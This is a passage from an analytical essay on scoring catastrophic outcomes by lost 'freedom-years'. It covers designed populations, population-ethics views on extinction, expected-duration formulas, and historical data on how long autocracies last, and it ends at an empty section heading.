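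A group's freedom can also differ from the freedom of its individual members. Cohen described workers who are each free to escape their class by starting a business, but who can't all do so because there are openings for only a few. A world regime might likewise let any one citizen move to a self-governing colony that has room for only a thousand people. Counting each citizen's options separately would then overstate how free the population is.

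### People designed to approve

A dictator who designs his subjects to approve of him is a hard case for all of these measures. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill points out that such a ruler might not need surveillance or police, because nobody would ever rebel. This matters for measuring freedom, so it is useful to compare a regime that keeps its walls and prohibitions although nobody minds them with one that has removed them because nobody will ever want to cross them.

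| Measure | Barriers remain | No barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of preferences | No loss | No loss |
| Options weighted by people's own preferences | Little loss | Little loss |
| Options counted, or weighted by variety and an outside standard of quality | Large loss | Little loss |
| Freedom from domination | Large loss | Large loss |
| Collective self-government | Large loss | Disputed |

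The version with barriers is a modern form of an old puzzle. If freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a slave could become perfectly free by wanting only what he is allowed to do. Most theorists of option-freedom therefore say that freedom concerns whatever a person might want to do, so their measures show a large loss here. A measure that weights options by the subjects' own preferences misses this loss, because the subjects see no value in anything the ruler has forbidden.

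Once the barriers are gone, Carter's measure of option-freedom would show almost no loss, because people could read the banned books, criticise the ruler or vote him out if they wanted to. That result is uncomfortable, but a defender of the Ability View could reply that someone built to feel horror at the thought of dissent isn't really able to dissent, much as a person with a severe fear of flying isn't able to board a plane. This reply works for people who feel horror, but less well for people who calmly consider dissent and find it uninteresting.

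In John Christman's theory of positive liberty, whether a desire to conform makes a person unfree depends on how she formed it. The desire is compatible with freedom if she had reasonable alternatives, knew of them, and weighed them up. It makes her unfree if it came from manipulation or deceit. The designed population fails this test, though it is harder to say how its origins differ from an ordinary upbringing, which nobody consents to either. The difference seems to be that designers control the result more precisely than parents, who often fail when they try to raise obedient children.

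People remain dominated as long as the ruler can redesign or punish them at will. Pettit's practical test for domination, which Sparrow explains, is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. But the test relies on their having an accurate sense of where they stand, so the designed subjects would pass it even though they are dominated.

Collective self-government is the hardest entry to fill in. The population has every formal power to change course, but the designer has made sure it will never use that power. I would count this as a nearly complete loss, since the designer has already settled the outcome of every future vote. MacAskill's case without a dictator is more difficult. A whole generation might, with the best of intentions, design its children to share the moral views of the day. The children would still be less able to correct their parents' mistakes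 than any generation before them.

### Whether extinction takes freedom from anyone

Extinction could count as an enormous loss of freedom or as almost none, depending on whether we have reason to create people who would be free or only to give freedom to people who will exist anyway. This is a question in population ethics, which studies how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Schmidt sets out how the main views apply to freedom.

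The total view adds up everybody's freedom. On this view, extinction removes all the freedom the baseline future would have contained, so *d* is 1 for as long as that future would have lasted. No outcome can score higher in any year if freedom cannot be negative.

The average view measures outcomes by freedom per person, so whether extinction counts as a loss depends on how free future people would have been. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average freedom of 1, and that without extinction another 900 billion would live. If those later people averaged 1.5, survival would raise the all-time average to 1.45, so extinction would be a loss. If they averaged 0.8, survival would lower it to 0.82, so extinction would count as an improvement. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the average view, since a life at 0.8 could still be pleasant and fairly free.

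On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so people who never exist lose nothing. Extinction still deprives everyone alive at the time of their remaining years, which might come to about forty freedom-years if the average person had forty years left. The thousand-year dictatorship removed 60% of freedom, a loss of 600 freedom-years, so it is fifteen times worse than extinction on these views. On the total view, extinction is worse whenever the baseline future would have lasted more than 600 years.

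The comparison requires a wide person-affecting view, which compares whoever lives in 2500 under the dictatorship with whoever would have lived then without it. A narrow view compares only individuals who would exist in both cases. A world dictatorship would soon change who meets whom and which children are born, so hardly any of its later subjects would have existed otherwise. On a narrow view, almost none of them would have lost anything, so that view is useless for ranking long-term outcomes of any kind.

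For people who are unsure which view is right, Schmidt also describes a compromise that keeps the total view but adds a neutral range. An extra life with freedom above the range makes the world better, one within it makes no difference, and one below it makes the world worse. With a range from 0.2 to 0.4, a regime that held everyone at 0.1 would be worse than extinction. This partly fixes the problem that freedom scores can't go below zero, although it still doesn't distinguish an idle prisoner from a tortured one.

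A high risk of extinction can make people less free now, even if extinction never happens. The philosopher Maria Paola Ferretti argues that a person's freedom depends on how likely she is to be able to use her options. Someone whose partner plans to play Russian roulette with her while she sleeps is already less free, even if the chamber turns out to be empty. This loss matters to people alive today, but it is tiny compared with the disputed loss of freedom for people who might never be born.

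Calculating *d* will not settle that disagreement, so the ranking should list extinction twice, once under the total view and once under a wide person-affecting view.

### A scoring sheet for freedom loss

For outcomes that people survive, we can score three losses separately. Each score is the share of the baseline that is missing, from 0 to 1.

| Component | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal options | People can do all that they could in the baseline future | About half is gone, judged by quality and variety | They can do almost nothing |
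| Protection from arbitrary power | Everyone powerful is as accountable as in the baseline | Checks work for some people or some matters | Rulers can do anything to anyone with impunity |
| Collective self-government | People can replace rulers and rewrite the constitution | They can change ordinary policies but not the rulers | They can change nothing |

In an invented regime called the Stewardship, a council of twelve rules the world and chooses its own successors. It has abolished poverty, and people travel, marry and worship as they like. They have 1.2 times today's personal options, but they would have had 1.5 times today's in the baseline future, so the loss is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. Courts settle disputes between citizens but can't hear a case against the council, which occasionally makes people disappear. That might be a loss of 0.7 in protection. Citizens elect only local mayors, a loss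 of 0.9 in self-government.

By comparison, people in a poor republic govern themselves about as well as in the baseline but have far less to choose from. Its losses are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.1. We calculate *d* for each outcome by multiplying each loss by its weight and adding the results.

| Weights for options, protection and self-government | Stewardship | Poor republic |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.60 | 0.22 |
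| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 0.66 | 0.17 |

Over a thousand years, the Stewardship removes 320 freedom-years under one set of weights and 660 under another. The poor republic becomes the worse of the two once personal options get more than about 74% of the total weight, with the rest split evenly between protection and self-government. Someone who regards freedom purely as the ability to do things might well go that high. I would start with equal weights, mainly because self-government allows a population to notice and reverse its other losses, but that is a judgement we can't prove from the sheet.

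Adding the losses assumes that a gain in one component can make up for a loss in another. Someone who thinks options are worth little when a council can withdraw them at will could instead take the geometric mean of what remains. For the Stewardship, this is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.29, which gives a loss of 1 − 0.29 = 0.71.

On the sheet, personal options should cover only what people can do in an ordinary year. The risk that the council might interfere one day belongs under protection, and marking down both scores for it would count the danger twice. An average can also hide a badly treated minority, so minimum levels of freedom and extra weight for the least free need separate treatment.

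### What the annual indices can and can't supply

Existing country ratings are useful for the middle of the scoring sheet, where we can ask whether an imagined regime is more like present-day Singapore or present-day Belarus. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates every country each year, with up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts on each country about elections, courts, the press and much else, and combines their answers into indices from 0 to 1.

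These indices are much less useful at the extremes. Their scales have to distinguish between existing countries, so today's worst dictatorships already score near the bottom, which leaves little room for anything worse. North Koreans can at least hope to escape to another country, and foreign governments may one day put pressure on their rulers, but nobody under a world state could hope for either. The indices also barely measure the options that people lose through hunger or heat, so a free country in a ruined climate could keep a high score.

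Freedom measures based on expert questionnaires would be most misleading for the designed population. If its ruler needed no censors or police and won every honest election with 99% of the vote, an expert filling in the usual questionnaire would report a free press, fair elections and no political prisoners.

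## Estimating how long an outcome would last

A dictatorship that removes 60% of people's freedom causes a loss of 60 freedom-years if it lasts 100 years and 60,000 if it lasts 100,000 years. Freedom loss usually varies only between 0 and 1, while plausible durations range from decades to millions of years. A mistake about duration can therefore distort a ranking far more than a mistake about severity.

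### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, split the value of a change into three factors. They take some feature of the world, such as a dictator's rule, and an event that makes the feature last longer. Persistence is how long the feature lasts if the event happens (*T*). Contingency is the share of that time that would not have happened without the event (Δ*T*/*T*). Significance is the average value, good or bad, of each unit of added time (Δ*V*/Δ*T*). The product is the change in value:

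Δ*V* = significance × persistence × contingency

In their example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It would have been present in the second and third periods anyway, so the event adds only the first and fourth. Persistence is 4, contingency is 1/2, and significance is 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. Their product is 9, the same as the sum of 1 and 8. Splitting the total into these factors is useful when we can roughly estimate each one but can't estimate the total directly.

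For a catastrophe, significance is the freedom people lose per year, persistence is how long the loss lasts, and contingency is the fraction of the loss that would not have happened without the event. Suppose a coup leads to a thousand-year world dictatorship that removes 0.6 freedom-years per year, but without the coup a similar regime would have taken power two hundred years later and fallen at the same date. Contingency is then 0.2, so the loss due to the coup is 120 freedom-years instead of 600. Comparing the dictatorship with the baseline future doesn't account for the later regime, because the baseline excludes the outcome we are scoring. We therefore need contingency when we estimate what preventing a particular event would achieve, but not when we rank outcomes in general.

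MacAskill and colleagues also warn that multiplying two averages does not usually give the average of the product. For example, a regime might be equally likely to be mild and durable (a freedom loss of 0.1 for 10,000 years) or harsh and brief (0.9 for 100 years). The expected loss is the average of 1,000 and 90, or 545 freedom-years. Multiplying the average severity, 0.5, by the average duration, 5,050 years, gives 2,525, more than four times the correct figure.

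### A formula for expected duration

The exit rate (*h*) is the chance per year that the bad condition ends and baseline freedom returns. The background end rate (*b*) is the chance per year that the baseline future would have ended anyway, for example because an unrelated pandemic would have killed everyone. The loss stops as soon as either happens. After an exit, people are as free as they would have been, and after the baseline future would have ended, there is no more freedom to lose. If both rates are constant, the chance that the loss is still going on after *t* years is e<sup>−(*h*+*b*)*t*</sup>. Adding this up over all future years gives

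expected duration = 1/(*h* + *b*)

Multiplying the expected duration by the freedom loss, *d*, gives the expected loss in freedom-years. Suppose a dictatorship has a freedom loss of 0.6 and an exit rate of 1 in 1,000 per year, and the background end rate, *b*, is 1 in 100,000 per year. The loss lasts 990 years on average and totals 594 freedom-years. Nobody recovers from extinction, so its exit rate is zero and its expected duration is 1/*b*, or 100,000 years. On the total view, which counts the freedom of everyone who would have lived, extinction has a freedom loss of 1 and is 168 times as bad as the dictatorship.

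Besides constant rates, this calculation assumes a steady population, a steady baseline and full recovery.

If the population grows, later years contain more people, so durable outcomes become worse relative to brief ones. If the population grew in proportion to time, halving *h* + *b* would quadruple the loss instead of doubling it. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) models a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a constant speed, so the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. In parts of the model, dividing the combined rate by ten multiplies the stakes by about ten thousand.

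A shrinking population has the opposite effect. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reports a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion people are yet to be born. A population decline of 1% a year would be equivalent to adding 0.01 to *b*. Extinction would then eliminate about 100 freedom-years for a population of today's size, and the dictatorship about 54, so extinction would be less than twice as bad.

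If freedom would have risen without a regime, the regime can do most of its damage late. Suppose people would have had today's level of freedom for two centuries and then twice as much, but a regime holds them at today's level throughout. This causes no loss for the first two centuries. With an annual exit rate of 1 in 100, the regime will probably fall before it does any harm, and the expected loss is about 13 years of today's freedom. With an annual exit rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is about 810 years, or sixty times as much.

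The assumption of full recovery is the riskiest of the three, because how a bad period ends can affect the total loss much more than how long it lasts. Suppose the 594-freedom-year dictatorship has a one in ten chance of ending in a war that kills everyone. This adds about 9,900 freedom-years to the expected loss. If everyone survives but people only ever regain 95% of their baseline freedom, the shortfall adds about 4,950.

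### Why the unlikely case dominates

We rarely know an exit rate even roughly. Suppose we think a new regime is probably fragile but might be very durable, so we give a 90% chance to an exit rate of 1 in 100 and a 10% chance to an exit rate of 1 in a million. We keep the background end rate at 1 in 100,000.

| | Chance | Expected duration | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile regime | 90% | 99.9 years | 90 years |
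| Durable regime | 10% | 90,909 years | 9,091 years |
| Total | | | about 9,200 years |

The regime will more likely than not be gone within a century, but the unlikely case in which it lasts longer accounts for 99% of its expected duration. A historian who forecast its early fall would therefore probably be right, but the forecast would be almost no help in estimating the expected loss.

Averaging the exit rates before converting them to a duration is a serious error. The average rate is about 1 in 111, which suggests a duration of 111 years and makes the regime look less than an eightieth as bad as it is. Refining the estimate for the most likely case doesn't help much. If the fragile regime turned out to be twice as fragile, the expected duration would fall by only about 45 years, but it would fall by half if the chance of the durable regime were 5% instead of 10%. Research time is therefore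 better spent on whether a very durable version of an outcome is possible at all than on how long the typical version would last.

Because of the same uncertainty, the longer a regime has survived, the longer we should expect it to continue, even if its true exit rate never changes. If the regime in the table is still in power after a century, the chance that it is the durable kind rises from 10% to about 23%. After five centuries it is 94%, because nearly all fragile regimes would have fallen by then. Tarsney makes the general point that when we are unsure of such a rate, the further ahead we look, the closer the rate we use should be to the lowest one we think possible.

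### Exit rates that fall or rise with age

Exit rates can also change over time. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can at first count on only ten years in power. They use those ten years to make another twenty very likely, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with a rocket that is fast enough never to fall back to Earth.

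Suppose that the leaders have an 80% chance of getting through each stage. Each stage is twice as long as the last and they are four-fifths as likely to complete it, so it adds about 1.6 times as much to the expected duration. The total grows without limit unless something else ends the baseline future. They have about an 11% chance of completing ten stages, which takes more than 10,000 years. If they instead faced the same 20% risk every decade, they would have about a 1% chance of lasting two centuries. When stages double in length, the chance of getting through each one must be below 50% for the expected duration to be finite in a baseline future that never ends.

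Other conditions become more fragile as they age. A dictator gets old, a state that spreads across several stars becomes harder to coordinate, and a regime may use up the resources it depends on. The table compares three invented regimes that have each lasted a century and have an exit rate of 1 in 1,000 at that point. The last column again uses a background end rate of 1 in 100,000.

| How the exit rate changes after the first century | Chance of reaching year 10,000 without an exit | Expected further duration of the loss |
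|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to age | Practically none | About 310 years |
| Stays constant | About 1 in 20,000 | 990 years |
| Falls in inverse proportion to age | 63% | About 53,500 years |

An observer in year 100 who could measure the exit rate perfectly would still not know which of these regimes she lived under. She would have to look for causes by asking whether the regime depends on one person's health, whether its opponents are getting weaker, and whether it has outlasted the kinds of crisis that brought down similar regimes. The lifespans of past regimes are also some evidence, but their rulers had few of the tools that might make the exit rate fall.

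Even a very stable lock-in would probably end at some point. A superintelligent AI enforcing it could meet a disaster it had failed to predict, or could choose to end the lock-in. If the AI had imposed it only as a means to some other goal, it would have a reason to stop once it found a better means, so greater intelligence doesn't always imply a lower exit rate. One informal guess is that the yearly chance of an end is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion. The higher figure comes from the 99.999% reliability target for telephone and electricity networks. That target is a poor guide because it measures how much of the year a network is running, which is only weak evidence of the chance that the network fails for good.

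This enormous range of exit rates makes a huge difference to the expected duration only if humanity would otherwise have been very safe. With a background end rate of 1 in 100,000, the higher exit rate gives an expected duration of 50,000 years and the lower one gives 100,000. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, cites an estimate that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. If the background end rate were as low as 1 in a billion, the higher exit rate would give about 100,000 years and the lower one about a billion.

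### Do long-run effects wash out?

Many people doubt that anything we do now, except perhaps to prevent extinction, will make a lasting difference. Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, makes no exception for preventing extinction. He argues that we can't be justified in believing that any action we could take now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. One of his reasons is that we can't tell which actions would be better on that timescale, and he applies this even to preventing nuclear war. Chains of cause and effect also break. If a chain has an even chance of breaking each century, it has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

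This objection has little force against a ranking that mostly looks ten thousand years ahead, because Schwitzgebel's claim concerns a period a hundred thousand times longer. The objection also conflates two kinds of fading. A bad regime may fall (persistence), or it may last but a similar one would have arisen anyway (contingency). Someone who says that effects fade should specify which kind they mean, because the first makes the regime less bad, while the second makes preventing it less useful.

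MacAskill replies in the Forethought essay that constant change in the past doesn't guarantee constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. Much political change has happened because rulers die, can't control their successors' values, face rivals abroad and are surprised by new technology. Any of these causes might disappear. A very low exit rate is therefore possible, which is all that the arithmetic of the unlikely case requires, but we can't estimate its probability from this argument.

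Tarsney formalises the idea of fading by modelling events in the far future that cancel the effect of what we do now. A later catastrophe that kills everyone would cancel the benefit of preventing extinction, and a new civilisation that arises in our place would cancel the harm of failing to prevent it. If these events occur at a rate of *r* per year, the chance that our effect survives to time *t* is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. For extinction, *r* is the sum of the background end rate and the rate at which replacements appear, so his model for a population that stays on Earth is essentially the duration formula above.

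He uses it to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to reduce existential risk would, on a deliberately low estimate, raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. If people stay on Earth in constant numbers, the second option does more good only if *r* is below about 1.2 in 100 million. If they settle the stars, *r* can be as high as 1.35 in 10,000. Thorstad thinks this second limit is too high, because settlers would fill one planet before leaving for the next. If they spend a thousand years at each stop, *r* must be almost ten times lower.

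These thresholds depend heavily on Tarsney's pessimistic inputs. If $1 million improved the odds of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and the Solar System eventually held 100 times as much value as it does today, the threshold for *r* would rise to 6 in 1,000, even without space settlement. Uncertainty about *r* also strengthens the case for prioritising the long term. A 1 in 1,000 chance of space settlement, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* would then be at most 1 in a million, are enough to make the second option about 47 times as good as the first.

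Tarsney is uneasy about this result because the whole advantage may depend on assumptions that are jointly less likely than 1 in a billion billion. Many people think it fanatical to let such tiny chances settle a decision. The 10% chance in the example of the durable regime is far larger, and a background end rate of 1 in 100,000 per year also limits the problem. At that rate, no loss can last more than 100,000 years on average, so a scenario with a one-in-a-million chance adds at most a tenth of a year. Tiny probabilities dominate the comparison only when the baseline future is almost perfectly safe. A reasonable precaution is to repeat the calculation without any scenario whose probability is below 1% and see whether the order of the outcomes changes.

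Tarsney also suspects that *r* is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for extinction, since later generations can undo a reform or achieve it themselves. The same would be true of bad political changes, which is a reason to give a political catastrophe a fairly high exit rate unless something specific about it, such as a ruler who never dies, would make it last longer.

### High background risk

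Many people who think preventing extinction is enormously valuable also think the risk of extinction is high. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that the second belief undermines the first. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk, *r*, so the expected future is worth (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. That is four centuries if the risk is 20% and almost a thousand if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in either case, because when the risk is higher, a tenth of it is a larger reduction but the future it protects is shorter.

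A risk of 20% per century corresponds to a background end rate of about 1 in 450 a year. Extinction then means a loss of about 450 freedom-years, and the dictatorship with an annual exit rate of 1 in 1,000 means a loss of about 186, so extinction is 2.4 times as bad instead of 168 times. The regime that might be fragile or durable would be expected to last about 120 years instead of 9,200. High background risk lowers the stakes of all durable outcomes, especially those that would otherwise have lasted longest.

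Thorstad shows how easily people overlook later risks to humanity's survival. One estimate of the value of a $250 billion biosecurity programme assumed that humanity would survive for another million years. On its most favourable figures, the programme cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved. When Thorstad allowed for a 20% risk per century from all causes, and assumed that the programme would reduce risk only in this century, the cost rose to $250 per year of life saved. He also criticises calculations that multiply a tiny reduction in risk by all the people who could live in the next billion years. The risk per century would have to be below about 2 in a million for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long.

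The standard reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. In *High risk, low reward*, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. If the high risk lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend to someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first should work hard to survive, but the second should probably try to enjoy the time left. MacAskill (2020) agrees in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that if the risk stays high indefinitely, we lose the reason for thinking it so important to prevent extinction.

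Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. He finds the argument that humanity will become wiser short on detail. He takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In that model, societies spend more on safety as they get richer and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas most people who expect a high risk blame new technology. He also objects that it assumes societies will divide their resources as well as possible. Some safety measures are themselves dangerous. For example, technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also be used to send them towards it.

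His critics answer that the safe future doesn't have to be likely for the expected stakes to be high. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues, in a discussion of *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, that a 99% chance of low stakes has surprisingly little effect on the expected stakes. The calculation is the same as for the durable regime, but with *b* in place of *h*. If we give a 90% chance to a background end rate of 1 in 450 and a 10% chance to one of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from extinction is about 10,400 freedom-years.

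One participant in that discussion changed their mind on realising that humanity's expected future is long even if the risk falls gradually, in inverse proportion to the number of centuries passed. If the risk is 20% this century, 10% in the next, 6.7% in the one after that, and so on, humanity has about a 14% chance of lasting a million years. It can expect to survive for about 1,700 of the next 10,000 centuries, compared with four if the risk stays at 20%.

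Chappell's reply seems right as a point about averages, and Wilkinson also finds a reply by Chappell to Thorstad persuasive. But that point doesn't establish how likely the safe future is. Someone who gave it a 1 in 10,000 chance could accept the arithmetic and still think that extinction would take away only a few centuries. Since *b* affects every durable outcome, a ranking should use the same range of background end rates for all of them. Otherwise, assuming a dangerous world when scoring a dictatorship and a safe one when scoring extinction would determine their order in advance.

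### Civilisations that might replace ours

An exit rate of exactly zero for extinction assumes that nobody would replace humanity, which MacAskill questions in the Forethought essay. If people die out but most other mammals survive, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species will develop high intelligence and build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth remains habitable. If none does, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the universe. Together, these leave roughly a 25% chance that it stays empty. If the replacement civilisation would be about as good as ours, preventing extinction is perhaps 75% less valuable than it first appears.

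The chance that another civilisation replaces ours can lower extinction's ranking a great deal if we expect a billion-year future, but hardly at all over the next ten thousand years. Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that replacements appear at a rate of no more than 1 in a million per year, although plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise in the universe differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. If we use that upper limit as the exit rate for extinction, and the background end rate is 1 in 100,000 per year, the expected loss falls from 100,000 years to about 91,000. If the background end rate is 1 in a billion per year, the expected loss falls from a billion years to about a million.

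How long it took for another civilisation to arise would also depend on the cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed only humans would leave other mammals to evolve, while a disaster that killed all complex life would leave a much longer gap. An AI that killed everyone might start its own civilisation at once, but this could make up for some of the loss only if its members were capable of freedom and had some.

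Newcomers might also be less free than people would have been. If they had half our baseline freedom, their arrival would offset only half of the loss in each later year. Someone who values only human freedom can leave the exit rate at zero. On a wide person-affecting view, replacement changes nothing, because the forty or so freedom-years lost to extinction all belong to people alive when it happens.

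## Scoring a totalitarian lock-in

Totalitarian regimes have existed, so we can estimate their freedom loss (*d*) partly from history. The exit rate (*h*) is harder to judge, because a regime that lasted for thousands of years would probably need tools that Stalin and Mao lacked.

### What totalitarian regimes controlled

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan thinks that totalitarian regimes, unlike other dictatorships, wanted to remake human behaviour so that people with ordinary selfish concerns would serve their rulers willingly. Few people want to change that much, so the rulers relied on threats, which they made believable by carrying them out on a huge scale.

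Caplan lists the common features of totalitarian regimes, following the historian Richard Pipes: an ideology that covered all of life, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of the media and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. Central command made people depend on the state for their living. Communist regimes also made it hard for peasants to move to the cities and for anyone to travel abroad. Caplan estimates that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians, including 30 million who starved in Mao's Great Leap Forward.

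Even so, control was never complete. Many people joined the party for the perks, and Nazi Germany tried to run nearly every area of life only in the last years of the war. After Stalin's death, the Soviet Union freed most of its slave labourers and kept the population afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Ordinary autocracies leave people alone much more, and Caplan thinks many provide reasonable prosperity and happiness. He puts China after Mao in this group because most people could return to fairly normal lives, although the party kept its monopoly on power.

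The illustrative scores below use the scoring sheet's three components. The last two columns give *d*, first with equal weights and then with 80% of the weight on personal options.

| | Options | Protection | Self-government | *d*, equal weights | *d*, mostly options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian rule at the height of the terror | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Totalitarian rule after the terror | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
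| Ordinary autocracy | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

A regime that lasted for centuries would probably fit the second row for most of that time. Caplan notes that regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and that later leaders cared less about remaking human nature than about keeping control. Drugs or genetic engineering might also make people docile enough to rule without much violence, but this would not give them any more self-government. A reasonable central estimate of *d* is therefore 0.8, with a range from 0.6 to 0.9.

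Totalitarian rule may also make other disasters more likely. Officials are afraid to report bad news because it sounds like disloyalty, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. If such blunders add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of extinction while the earlier dictatorship lasts (freedom loss 0.6, exit rate 1 in 1,000), its expected loss on the total view rises from 594 freedom-years to about 1,570. The added risk then does more harm than the oppression. Totalitarian rule could also make disasters less likely. Such regimes are good at tasks that mainly require brute force and resources, as Stalin's rapid development of nuclear weapons showed, so they might cope well with a danger they took seriously.

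### How long autocracies have lasted

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records when 280 autocratic regimes began and ended between 1946 and 2010. It counts a regime as over when the rules about who can lead the country change. Iran has therefore had two autocratic regimes since 1925, the Shahs' monarchy and the clerical government, although each has had more than one leader.

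The median regime lasted 14 years. If the exit rate *h* is constant, half of all regimes have ended when e<sup>−14*h*</sup> = 0.5, so *h* is ln 2/14, or about 5% a year. Dividing 1 by 14, which gives 7%, would be correct only if 14 years were the mean. At 5% a year, a regime has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. The rate ranges from about 2% a year for monarchies to 13% for military regimes.

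These are the rates at which regimes end, but *h* should be the rate at which freedom returns. More than half of the breakdowns replaced one autocracy with another, as when Idi Amin overthrew Milton Obote in Uganda in 1971. Unbroken periods of autocracy lasted a median of 23 or 28 years, depending on the dataset, which implies an exit rate of 3% or 2.5% a year. How a regime falls also seems to matter. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell by force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. Geddes and colleagues warn that other differences between the countries might explain this gap.

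The regimes Caplan describes are more like those that came out of violent social revolutions, which tend to last longer than other authoritarian regimes. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) covers all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. According to *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020), a news report on the study by The World, revolutionary regimes averaged nearly 40 years in power and others 15. Dividing 1 by each average gives a yearly chance of ending of about 2.5% for revolutionary regimes and 6.7% for others.

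Lachapelle and colleagues attribute the difference to the military threats that revolutions provoke. Regimes that survive these threats end up with a united party, loyal security forces and no organised rivals. The evidence is thin because there have been only about twenty such regimes since 1900. Several are still in power, so their average lifespan will probably rise. On the other hand, a regime's lifespan can overstate how long its severe oppression lasted. The figures count all 74 years of Soviet rule, although the worst oppression ended with Stalin's death in 1953.

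Empires have lasted longer, averaging about 220 years across the 41 ancient empires that Samuel Arbesman studied in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011). He found no sign that their risk of collapse changed with age, which implies a yearly risk of about 0.45%. Marten Scheffer and colleagues, in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), studied a larger set of premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose for roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. Neither pattern suggests that states normally become safer with age.

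On historical evidence alone, *h* is between 0.5% and 5%. A regime with a *d* of 0.8 and an *h* of 2.5% eliminates only 32 freedom-years, which would put totalitarianism near the bottom of a long-run ranking. To rank it higher, we need a reason to think a future regime could avoid what ended the earlier ones.

### Why the old regimes fell

Caplan believes totalitarian rule could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Economic failure doesn't explain the later changes in communist regimes, because their rule was very secure while millions were starving, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

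The weak point of past totalitarian regimes was succession. Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes and killed far fewer people, Deng Xiaoping dropped most of Mao's programme, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms. Caplan thinks these leaders had lost faith in the system, partly because people in freer countries were plainly richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime can protect its officials' faith by isolating the country, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and eventually becomes so weak that other countries could remove it at little risk.

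A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no freer country to envy, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks a world of a few totalitarian states, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would also be more stable than the twentieth-century world was, though one state might break up and a fragment of it might liberalise.

Caplan is less worried about surveillance of the public, because the old regimes controlled ordinary dissent without it. Secret sceptics who rose through the party were a greater danger to them. Brain scans or genetic tests might expose such people, and life extension might make succession unnecessary. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in perfect health.

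His claim is compatible with an estimate, cited by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. The estimate comes from Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies long-term risks. The average dictator loses power to a coup or revolt long before old age would kill him, whereas Stalin and Mao had already dealt with their rivals.

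If several independent causes could end a regime, the total exit rate is roughly the sum of their separate rates, so removing one cause does little to prolong the regime while the others remain. Suppose that each year a regime has a 2% chance of ending through rebellion, 1% through foreign pressure, 1% through ageing and succession, 0.5% through gradual changes in the rulers' values, and 1 in 100,000 through rare accidents. The durations below use the usual background end rate of 1 in 100,000.

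| Causes removed | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| None | 22 years |
| Ageing and succession | 29 years |
| Also foreign pressure | 40 years |
| Also rebellion | 200 years |
| Also changes in values | 50,000 years |

Nearly all the time added to a regime's rule comes from removing the last remaining threat to it. For example, a technology that made a regime perfectly safe from its own citizens might keep it in power for only a few more decades if its rulers still died and disagreed with each other.

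### Caplan's estimate

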